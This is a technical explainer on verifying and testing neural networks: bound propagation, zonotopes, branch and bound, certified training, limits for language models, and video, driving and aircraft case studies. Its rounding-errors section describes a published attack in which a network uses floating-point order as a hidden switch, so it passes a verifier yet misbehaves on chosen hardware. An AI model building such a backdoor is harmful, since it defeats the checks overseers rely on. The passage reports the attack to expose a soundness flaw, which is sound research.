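When a = 1, these conditions force h = z. When a = 0, they force h = 0. The optimiser then minimises y. If a can temporarily take fractional values, the highest possible h is u(z − l)/(u − l), which is CROWN's upper line. Tight values of l and u therefore help this method too. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, computes them by bound propagation before it passes smaller networks to such an optimiser.

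Abstract interpretation pushes a whole shape through the network instead of a single point. The shape must always contain every value that the network could really produce. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, if the enlarged set satisfies a property, the network must satisfy it too. A popular shape is the zonotope, a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.3e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.3e₂. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. A ReLU that may switch doesn't, so the verifier adds a new coefficient, e₃, to cover the error:

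h₂ = 0.15 − 0.15e₁ + 0.15e₂ + 0.15e₃

y = x₂ − h₂ = 0.35 + 0.15e₁ + 0.15e₂ − 0.15e₃

The lowest value of y is 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.1, the same as CROWN's. On its own, this method can be too cautious. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says such techniques can make "stupid mistakes" by severely over-approximating, although they work well in practice.

Star sets also allow linear conditions on the coefficients. A verifier can therefore cut the set in two at e₂ = e₁, where h₂ switches, and follow each half exactly. The exact method can take far more computation, because the number of sets may double at every ReLU. But it can produce the complete set of inputs that violate a specification, as Ladner and colleagues note of NNV. The nnenum tool switches between coarse zonotopes and exact stars as needed.

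In branch and bound, the verifier first tries to prove the whole problem with a quick method for computing limits, such as CROWN. If that fails, it splits the problem, tries each part, and keeps splitting only the parts that remain unsettled. α,β-CROWN uses a multiplier β to include the condition that defines each part when it calculates that part's limits. Suppose a verifier needs a lower limit for 2x₂ − x₁ in the half where x₂ ≥ x₁. Without the condition, it combines the smallest x₂, 0.2, with the largest x₁, 0.8, and gets 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. But x₂ − x₁ is never negative in this half, so subtracting β(x₂ − x₁) with β ≥ 0 never raises the expression, and any lower limit for the result also holds for the original. With β = 1, the result is x₂, so the lower limit improves to 0.2. A graphics processor can do this for thousands of parts at once.

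| Method | Sound | Complete for ReLU networks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, CROWN or zonotopes without splitting | yes | no | SuperSimple |
| Exact star sets | yes | yes | nnenum, NNV's exact mode |
| SMT solving | yes | yes | Reluplex, Marabou, NeuralSAT |
| Mixed-integer programming | yes | yes | α,β-CROWN on smaller networks |
| Bound propagation or zonotopes with branch and bound | yes | yes | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT |

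These entries describe the mathematical methods, assuming exact arithmetic and correct code. In practice, a complete tool that would take a thousand years to solve a problem is no more useful than one that returns "unknown".

### Why the worst case is exponential

Katz and colleagues proved that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They did so by turning a famously hard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

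clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 otherwise. "Not C" is 1 − C. A final neuron adds up the n clauses, and its output reaches n only if every clause is true. Extra ReLUs keep each input close to 0 or 1. A verifier that can decide whether the output ever reaches n can therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

Anyone can check a proposed counterexample with one run of the network, which puts the problem in the class NP. Together the two facts mean that a method fast on every ReLU network would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

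This is the worst case, and practical networks can be much easier to verify. Reluplex proved one property of 41 ACAS Xu networks in 110 hours, using about 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of neuron states in each network. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often produced limits that settled all the others. But Reluplex timed out on four other networks when checking the same property, so the exponential worst case wasn't purely theoretical.

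### Splitting inputs and splitting ReLUs

A verifier can also split the input region. In the darker-pixel example, CROWN proves the specification if the region is split into four equal squares, while interval bounds need 16. Halving the range of each of d inputs gives 2^d boxes, the same growth as for a grid of tests. Verifiers usually split only where they need to, but if many inputs matter, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the effective dimension.

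Input splitting therefore suits problems with few inputs, even if the network is large. For example, one set of test networks in the 2026 competition have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, one for the distance to a car and four for the surroundings. They generate a picture of the car at that distance and then estimate the distance from the picture. PyRAT splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger ReLU networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

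If k ReLUs can switch within the region, ReLU splitting produces at most 2^k cases, whether the image has two pixels or 150,528. In the darker-pixel network, h₂ can switch in the large region. If the region is instead the box of radius 0.05 around (0.6, 0.4), x₂ − x₁ stays between −0.3 and −0.1, so h₂ is always off and interval bounds complete the proof without any split.

The linear classifier from the discussion of gradient search is an extreme case, because it has no ReLUs. It takes 784 pixels as input, each with a weight of size 0.01, and has a margin of 0.4. At a radius of 0.05, one pass of interval arithmetic proves that the margin can fall by at most 784 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.392, which leaves at least 0.008.

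A larger radius lets more ReLUs switch, and the time can rise steeply. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for robustness around five points. These are the times for the slowest of them, where the specification held at every radius:

| Radius | Time to prove |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds |

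The radius grew tenfold and the time about 2,400-fold, with the same network and the same five inputs.

ReluSplitter provides more evidence that switching matters. This program makes verification problems harder by rewriting the network so that more of its ReLUs can switch, without changing what the network computes. In the darker-pixel example, we could replace the harmless h₁ with 0.5 + ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x₂). This always equals x₂, but the verifier now has to handle two more neurons that can switch. Random testing would be exactly as likely to find a failure as before.

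Larger inputs also make proofs harder, though not in the same way that they weaken random search. A neuron's range is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its input weights. With weights of 0.01 and a radius of 0.002, its value can move by about 0.016 in either direction for 784 inputs and by about 3 for 150,528, so more inputs can make more ReLUs switch. The effect is weaker in image networks, because a neuron in an early layer usually reads only a small patch of the picture. However, larger pictures usually need larger networks, and the limits loosen from layer to layer.

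A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons. Its weights alone take about 4 GB, and running CROWN on a batch of 2,048 inputs took nearly 27 GB, more than the 24 GB on the graphics processor that most entrants used in the 2026 competition. Splitting the calculation across two processors halved the memory used on each. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights, and their method doesn't divide the slopes between processors.

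### Certified training

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. In interval-based certified training, each step computes interval bounds for a box around every training image and penalises the worst output the bounds allow. This pushes the network towards weights that keep the bounds tight. MTL-IBP, a recent version, combines this penalty with the ordinary adversarial penalty, because interval bounds alone overestimate the worst case so much that the network learns less well.

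Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train six networks for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the label is correct and the verifier also proved that nothing in the box changes it. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

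| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

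Training a network for provable robustness greatly lowers its accuracy. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers label well over 90% of images correctly, while the normal network trained for a radius of 8/255 labels 57.19% correctly and has a proof for only 35.49%. Timeouts explain little of the gap between the last two figures, since only 1.34% of verification tasks timed out.

At 2/255 the timeouts matter more. The wide network appears less robust than the normal one, but its certified accuracy could be as high as 74.6% if every specification that timed out were true, compared with 72.6% for the normal network. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (4.99%) timed out, and those tasks used about 35 days of computing time.

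It isn't clear how much of this drawback is unavoidable. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes theoretical results showing that every network has a close substitute for which interval bounds work well. But building the substitute probably takes exponential effort, so these results offer little practical help.

### What a specification leaves out

Critics often point out that a proof about small changes to known photographs does not apply to most of what a camera will see. This is largely true for image classifiers, and fuzzers that make only small changes have the same limitation. But a fuzzer can test any fog or rain that an image-editing program can draw, whereas a verifier first needs a mathematical description of every foggy picture it should cover.

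The objection is weaker when the inputs have a physical meaning, because the specifications can then cover whole ranges of inputs without a list of known examples. The ACAS Xu specifications cover ranges of distances, angles and speeds. In another set of problems in the 2026 competition, verification tools must determine whether safety conditions for a controller hold throughout a bounded state space of two to six dimensions.

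Researchers have tried to describe larger changes to pictures with fewer numbers. For the car-distance networks, they placed an image generator in front of the network under test. A proof then covers every picture the generator can produce from the allowed inputs, which may not include every picture a real camera would take. MetaRoom, a set of indoor scenes, describes the effect of moving the camera, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

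A stronger property is global robustness, which means that any two inputs within a small distance of each other, anywhere in the input space, must give similar outputs. To check it, the verifier has to compare two copies of the network over all possible inputs, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses zonotopes to work on the same problem. Even a successful proof would not show that the network's outputs are correct, because a network that gives every picture the same output is also globally robust.

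A specification can also be wrong. One of the original ACAS Xu properties said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The developers then decided this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes more generally that a proof checker can't catch a mistake in the specification.

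### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually model arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer cannot store the added 1. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the result can change.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how an attacker could exploit this, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and use it as a hidden switch. Such a network behaves well in exact arithmetic, where the verifier's proof is correct, but the same weights can produce completely different labels on hardware the attacker has chosen.

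This is a serious problem if the network comes from someone untrustworthy. For an honestly trained network, rounding normally changes the outputs only slightly, so it matters most when the proved margin is very small. A developer could require the proved margin to exceed the largest possible rounding error, but that requires a bound on the error for the actual hardware.

Another answer is to verify the program that will run, using general software verifiers like those studied in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). These model the arithmetic more realistically but currently don't scale well to large networks, while verifiers that assume exact arithmetic have handled robustness problems on networks with more than a million neurons.

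Rounding also complicates counterexamples. In 2026 the competition organisers ran every reported counterexample on the same version of the software. If the output fell short of a violation by 0.0001 or less, the tool that reported the counterexample still got its points, but the counterexample didn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

### Bugs in the verifiers

A verifier is itself a large program and can have bugs. In *DeepGalaxy*, Xie and Zhang (2022) tested three verifiers, Marabou, ERAN and Neurify, much as a fuzzer tests a network. They took a small digit classifier and a robustness specification, mutated them by shuffling weights, switching neurons and changing the radius, and looked for crashes or disagreements between the verifiers. They reported five bugs across the three verifiers. Developers had confirmed two and fixed one by publication.

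Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the verifiers share, so the competition also uses problems with known answers. One set contains 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them solvable, turned into networks much as in the NP-completeness proof. SoundnessBench plants counterexamples that gradient search has trouble finding, to catch tools that wrongly report that a property holds. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Some of these were failures to report a counterexample properly, which is less dangerous than a false proof.

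Proof certificates are a stronger remedy. The verifier records its reasoning, and a much smaller program checks each step. For the darker-pixel network, the certificate would contain the split at x₂ = x₁ and the two inequalities that follow. The checker needs no search strategy or graphics processor, so it has less code that could contain a bug. However, it must read the whole certificate, which can be very long if the verifier made millions of splits. Ladner and colleagues call such certificates a long-term goal for the competition but do not yet require them.

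Certificates would be particularly useful for software that AI writes. The AI coding tool Claude Code wrote Vibecheck, a strong entrant in 2026, under human direction over about two months. With a reliable checker, users wouldn't need to trust the verifier's code or its author. They would still have to trust the specification, the checker and the match between the verified network and the deployed one.

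### The distance to large language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters. The competition's two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their developers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

Verification research has reached language models roughly the size of VGGNet16, though with important limits. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and knew of no earlier end-to-end verification at that size. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers, and the researchers let those numbers vary slightly. They usually allowed changes of only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token,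 so the region around a sentence contains no other sentence. Their results for the whole network also rely on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, so they are weaker than a strict proof.

They also tried their method on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. It took about 2,700 seconds per input and certified 41.1% of cases. Sampling and gradient search showed that no method could have certified more than 90.9%, so much of the shortfall probably comes from loose limits.

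Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose a more meaningful region, which contains the sentences produced by replacing words with synonyms. They could verify only single layers of a language model, and write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They checked whether a simpler network, which researchers use to interpret a layer, stays close to the original layer. They did not prove anything about the text that the model produces. It might often be impossible to prove that the model's prediction stays the same, because replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21% of cases.

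*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a list of 1,280 prompts instead of continuous regions, and verifies one small mechanism that closes quotation marks in a modified GPT-2-sized model. It explicitly does not aim to verify arbitrary language models from end to end. Listing prompts can't go much further, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every sequence.

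Large open models have had about a trillion parameters since 2025, nearly 3,000 times as many as GPT-2 medium. Even if verifiers could handle models that size, someone would still have to define an honest or harmless answer as a condition on numbers.

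## Case studies: video, cameras and driving

A network that classifies video takes far more input values than one that classifies single images, and each test must run it on every frame. A video network can also fail in ways that testing one frame at a time will miss. For example, clips of a door opening and closing contain the same frames in opposite orders, so a network that confuses them has misread the order. If the network steers a car, its output changes what the camera records next, so one test may require a whole simulated drive.

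### Independent noise and camera movement

A clip of 16 colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels has an effective dimension d of 2,408,448 if every value can change independently. For a flat boundary that depends equally on all the values, the worst-case change is √(3d), or 2,688, times as strong as a typical random one, according to the earlier box calculation. If the same noise pattern repeats in every frame, as dirt on a lens would, d falls to 150,528 and the factor to 672.

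Six numbers describe how a camera is mounted slightly out of place, three for its position and three for its angles. The shift may change nearly every pixel in every frame, but all the combinations of ten values for each number make only a million clips.

Tests with pixel noise and tests with camera movement can't replace each other. Turning a camera by a few degrees can switch a pixel from black to white, a larger change than a small noise box allows, and most noise patterns don't match any camera movement.

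### Proofs about video classifiers

Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, made an early attempt using optical flow, the pattern of apparent motion between consecutive frames. They changed the flow in fixed steps and used a Lipschitz bound to cover the gaps between steps, as in the earlier grid argument. Their network combined VGG16, an image classifier, with a recurrent network that processes the frames in order. They used a gradient search to look for the nearest failure, and a separate search outwards from the original clip to establish a distance within which every change is safe.

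For a clip of a hammer throw, the gradient search found a failure at a Euclidean distance of 5,670, where the network labelled the clip "front crawl" with 99.86% confidence. After 1,000 iterations, the safe distance had reached only 52.95. The true limit could lie anywhere between these two distances, a factor of 107 apart. Computing the gradient took about 30 minutes per frame, and a single update of the safe distance could eventually take hours.

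*Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* introduced VideoStar, which extends star sets to whole clips and lets the pixel values vary. NNV3 now includes the method as VolumeStar. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on short clips of handwritten digits. The table also gives VideoStar's original results on traffic signs.

| Clips | Radius | Proved | Average time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
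| Traffic signs, 16 frames | 1/255 | 91.2% of 215 | 222 seconds |
| Traffic signs, 16 frames | 2/255 | 74.9% of 215 | 460 seconds |
| Traffic signs, 16 frames | 3/255 | 57.2% of 215 | 1,044 seconds |
| Digits, 4 frames | 1/255 | 7 of 10 | 36 seconds |
| Digits, 4 frames | 2/255 | 7 of 10 | 38 seconds |
| Digits, 4 frames | 3/255 | 7 of 10 | 36 seconds |

These proofs cover every combination of small changes across all frames, but the clips are simple. Each traffic-sign clip repeats one photograph with slight shifts to imitate a moving camera, so a network could recognise the sign from any single frame. The results therefore provide little evidence about errors that depend on the order of events. Tumlin and colleagues also note that extra frames and larger pictures increase memory use and running time.

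Restricting the noise to patterns shared between frames can make a proof much easier. For example, a neuron might detect movement by subtracting a pixel's value in one frame from its value in the next. If noise can change each value independently by up to ε, the difference can change by up to 2ε. If both frames receive the same noise, it cancels and the difference doesn't change.

Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026) built a verifier on this idea in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*. The verifier adds up all the weights attached to the same noise variable before computing a neuron's bounds, which makes the first layer's bounds exact. It then uses simpler methods to carry those bounds through the remaining layers. The specifications also confine the changes to a patch, such as a sticker on a car that stays in view for several frames.

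They tested it on 30-frame clips of 32 by 32 colour pixels. One network recognised five human activities, with 74.4% accuracy, and the other chose among three steering directions, with 84.2% accuracy. Each had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the clip, and three fully connected layers. The table gives the share of clips that the network classified correctly and the verifier proved robust. CROWN-IBP combines CROWN's linear limits with interval bounds.

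| Clips | Radius | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP | New method, with patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 12.3% |
| Activities | 0.001 | 0% | 2.1% | 19.4% |
| Activities | 0.0001 | 20.0% | 49.9% | 61.9% |
| Driving | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 84.2% |
| Driving | 0.001 | 0% | 5.6% | 84.2% |
| Driving | 0.0001 | 70.0% | 84.2% | 84.2% |

The older methods proved almost nothing even at a radius of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness step if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At a radius of 0.01, the new method verified every driving clip that the network classified correctly. Part of this gain may come from an easier specification. The column headings in the published results mention patches only for the new method, although the caption mentions them for both methods in that table.

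Varghese and colleagues also report beating VideoStar on traffic signs, with 99.98% of clips "verified" at a radius of 1/255 in a tenth of a second each. But that version of their method estimates the range of outputs from sampled points, which they acknowledge isn't strictly sound, and it ran on a different network. The figure is also odd, because 99.98% can't be a share of 215 clips, where a single miss would lower the result to 99.5%. VideoStar's slower results are stronger evidence because they come from proofs.

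Work on large video networks similarly gives up some certainty. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) studies geometric changes such as rotation, which take only a few parameters to describe. Its method runs a single curve through the parameter space and searches along it. The method handled large networks and long clips from two standard human-action datasets, but its verdicts are provably sound only under certain conditions. The paper reports no wrong verdicts on a large set of test problems.

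In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Babu (2025) attacks video models by training agents to choose changes that stay consistent over time, and reports that this takes fewer queries on average than earlier attacks.

### Testing a few image parameters

Most practical tools vary a few meaningful properties of the picture instead of searching over individual pixels. DeepTest, a 2017 tool for testing driving networks, applies nine changes to road scenes, including brightness, contrast, blur, rotation, fog and rain, and combines them to raise neuron coverage. Its oracle compares the network's steering angle for the altered picture with the human driver's angle for the original, and allows a difference based on the network's usual error. DeepTest found thousands of failures in three networks from a public driving contest.

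This oracle works for light fog, since the road still bends the same way. It is less reliable for a shifted or rotated image, because the camera might see the same thing if the car had drifted or turned, and the correct steering angle could then be different. The white road scenes that Harel-Canada and colleagues later generated with DeepTest show how badly a chain of changes can distort an image.

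VeriVis, from the same year, goes further by testing every distinct result of a transformation. It can do this because digital pictures have whole-number pixel positions and brightness levels. If a program adds the same whole number to every pixel, there are only 511 possible settings, from −255 to 255. Rotation has infinitely many angles, but if each new pixel copies the nearest old one, the picture changes at only finitely many of them. VeriVis calculates those angles and runs the network once for each distinct picture.

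If all of these runs pass, they prove the result for that photograph and transformation. This method needs no access to the network's weights, and it works on networks of any size, provided they run fast enough. But the proof doesn't cover the same rotation with a smoother way of blending pixels, or a rotation combined with fog. Combining transformations also multiplies the number of runs, so four transformations with 1,000 distinct settings each need 10¹² runs.

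A verifier can instead cover a continuous range of camera positions. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) did this for flat objects such as road signs and runways in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. A homography is the formula that converts one view of a flat surface into another. It gives each pixel's value as a curve that depends on the camera's angle. The method encloses each curve between straight-line segments, uses a Lipschitz bound to ensure the curve stays between them, and passes the result to a verifier.

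For a set of MNIST digits, the share proved fell quickly as the allowed sideways turn (yaw) grew:

| Largest yaw angle | Digits proved |
|---|---|
| 1° | 76% |
| 2° | 68% |
| 3° | 57% |
| 4° | 41% |
| 5° | 25% |
| 10° | 0% |

Reducing the problem to one parameter doesn't guarantee a proof. The traffic-sign networks did worse, with no proofs for any of six kinds of camera movement. Verification took almost an hour and a half on average, and there were 178 timeouts. In a case study of a network that reports whether a runway is visible, the method certified 16% of pictures for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree.

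Durand and colleagues take these results as signs of real weakness, which is plausible because the runway network had no robustness training. However, a missing proof doesn't show that the network mislabels any real picture, because the straight lines also enclose some pictures that no camera angle would produce. Running the network at a thousand angles between 0° and 1° would take little time, and any mislabelled picture among them would be a definite failure.

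The number of free directions also matters when interpreting comparisons between kinds of change. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) found that their network was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Some of that difference may follow from the definitions, because a noise box that lets each pixel change by up to ε contains every uniform brightness shift of up to ε. Robustness to the noise therefore can't be easier to achieve than robustness to those shifts.

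Elboher and colleagues also reused earlier answers, since a proof for one radius covers every smaller radius and a counterexample rules out every larger one. This cut the number of verifier runs by nearly 60%.

### Searching inside an image generator

An image generator can change one handwriting style into another, which adjusting brightness or rotation can't do. A generator is a network trained to turn a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. The tester changes the code instead of the pixels, and so can find failures on images very different from any stored photograph. However, the oracle can then misjudge the result, because the generator may produce a picture that no longer shows what it was supposed to show.

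Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a simple way of reducing such invalid pictures. Before drawing a picture, their tool moves its code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 the code is unchanged, and with ψ = 0.6 it moves 40% of the way to the average. Codes near the average tend to give more typical but less varied pictures. The tool then blends in features of a rival class until the classifier under test changes its label.

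People inspected 25 failing pictures for each setting, after an automatic filter had removed the least plausible ones. The table shows how many they accepted as valid examples of the intended class.

| Data | Codes unchanged (ψ = 1) | Codes moved (ψ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 11 of 25 (44%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 23 of 25 (92%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 13 of 25 (52%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |

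Without the adjustment, more than half of the reported digit failures were pictures that people didn't accept as the intended digit. Invalid pictures can therefore inflate a fuzzer's failure count, as can repeats of one defect. The improvement for digits is large enough to take seriously, but the improvement for CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance, since each group had only 25 pictures.

The more typical pictures were also less varied. On MNIST, the average perceptual distance between accepted pictures fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Finding the 20 valid failures at ψ = 0.6 still took 455 starting codes. The published "fault rate" of 4.39% is 20 divided by 455, so it measures the yield of the search, not how often the classifier fails on realistic digits.

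### Systems that act on what they see

Specifications for a closed-loop system, in which the network's outputs affect its later inputs, cover whole runs rather than single outputs. This is because a wrong steering command is harmless if the next one corrects it, and a series of individually minor errors can take a car off the road.

Verifiers can prove that a controller with few inputs meets such specifications. They compute the set of possible commands from the current set of states, then the set of states that those commands can lead to, and repeat. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 12 problems of this kind. In one, a car ahead brakes suddenly, and the verifier must show that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The controller has five inputs and issues a command every tenth of a second, so the proof must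 cover 50 consecutive commands. The sets usually grow at each step, because each one includes some states that the system can't reach.

For systems with cameras or detailed sensors, testers mostly rely on simulators. One approach searches over disturbances during a simulated run, such as gusts of wind or the actions of other drivers. If a run has 90 steps and two disturbance values per step, the search has 180 dimensions, so undirected sampling can perform badly even when the search doesn't include pixels. Tree search and reinforcement learning make the search easier by extending partial runs that look dangerous.

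*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) searches for failures with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It repeatedly trains the model on runs that come closer and closer to failure and uses it to generate new ones. This resembles multilevel splitting, but the model learns what dangerous runs have in common instead of only copying and slightly changing them. The method aims to find several types of failure, though it could still miss a type that never appears in the training runs.

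Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues varied the surroundings instead in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026). A neural network guided their simulated car along a winding track with three round obstacles, using a 100 by 50 pixel laser scan that it received every second. They searched for obstacle positions that would cause a crash. On the longest track, an average run lasted about 90 control steps, so the network received roughly 450,000 pixel values, all determined by six numbers, two for each obstacle.

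Their method grows a tree of simulated runs. It usually picks the run that came closest to a crash, moves one or more obstacles slightly, and resumes the simulation from the moment the car would first notice the change. The table gives the average number of obstacle layouts tested before the first crash, over 20 searches per method.

| Search | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
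| Uniform random sampling | 84 | 182 | 240 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 193 | 211 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 123 | 156 |
| Tree search, simplified version | 57 | 96 | 110 |

Random sampling did surprisingly well. Judging from its averages, 0.4% to 1.2% of layouts cause a crash, which is common enough for a few hundred tests to find one. If the tester had changed the 5,000 pixels of each scan independently, most of the scans wouldn't have matched any real arrangement of obstacles.

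The tree search needed fewer than half as many layouts on the long track, and about a third as much simulation because it reused the beginnings of earlier runs. With 20 searches, the average for random sampling has a standard error of about 22%, so the tree search's advantage on the long track is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The gap between tree search and Bayesian optimisation on the short track is not evidence that either method is better.

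### An aircraft controller with four inputs

A generator can also make a closed-loop proof possible for a controller that uses a camera. *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) did this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The controller receives a picture from a camera on the wing and steers towards the centreline. A verifier can't easily describe the set of all runway pictures, so the researchers trained a generator to draw them from four numbers:

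- the aircraft's distance from the centreline
- the angle between its heading and the runway
- two latent values for other variation in the picture

They then joined the generator to the controller, making the generated pixels an internal layer of one larger network, so the verifier had to split only a four-dimensional input region. For each small range of positions and headings, it computed the possible steering commands and where they could take the aircraft. The researchers proved that, for every image the generator can produce from the allowed values, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

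This guarantee is much more useful than robustness around a few photographs, because it concerns where the aircraft goes. But as with the car-distance networks, it covers only pictures the generator can produce, which may not include a wet runway at dusk. The researchers measured how well the generated pictures covered real ones. This can reveal gaps in coverage of the available photographs, but not of conditions that nobody photographed.

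*NNLander-VeriF* (2022) replaces the learned generator with a geometric model of the camera. This model is a network that computes which pixels the two edges of a runway would occupy, given the aircraft's position and the camera's properties. A ReLU network can't represent projection through a lens directly, because projection isn't piecewise linear, so the method changes coordinates first. An engineer can check the camera model line by line, which is hard to do with a trained generator. But the model draws only two lines on a plain background, so it leaves out shadows, tyre marks and rain.

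Elimelech and colleagues ran their experiments only in simulation, with no sensor noise, so the results don't show whether the same layouts would make a real car crash. Three obstacles are easy to set up on a test track, though, and a single crash there would confirm that the layout can cause one. A proof or a long run of passes in the simulator is harder to check, because a real failure may depend on something the simulator doesn't model.
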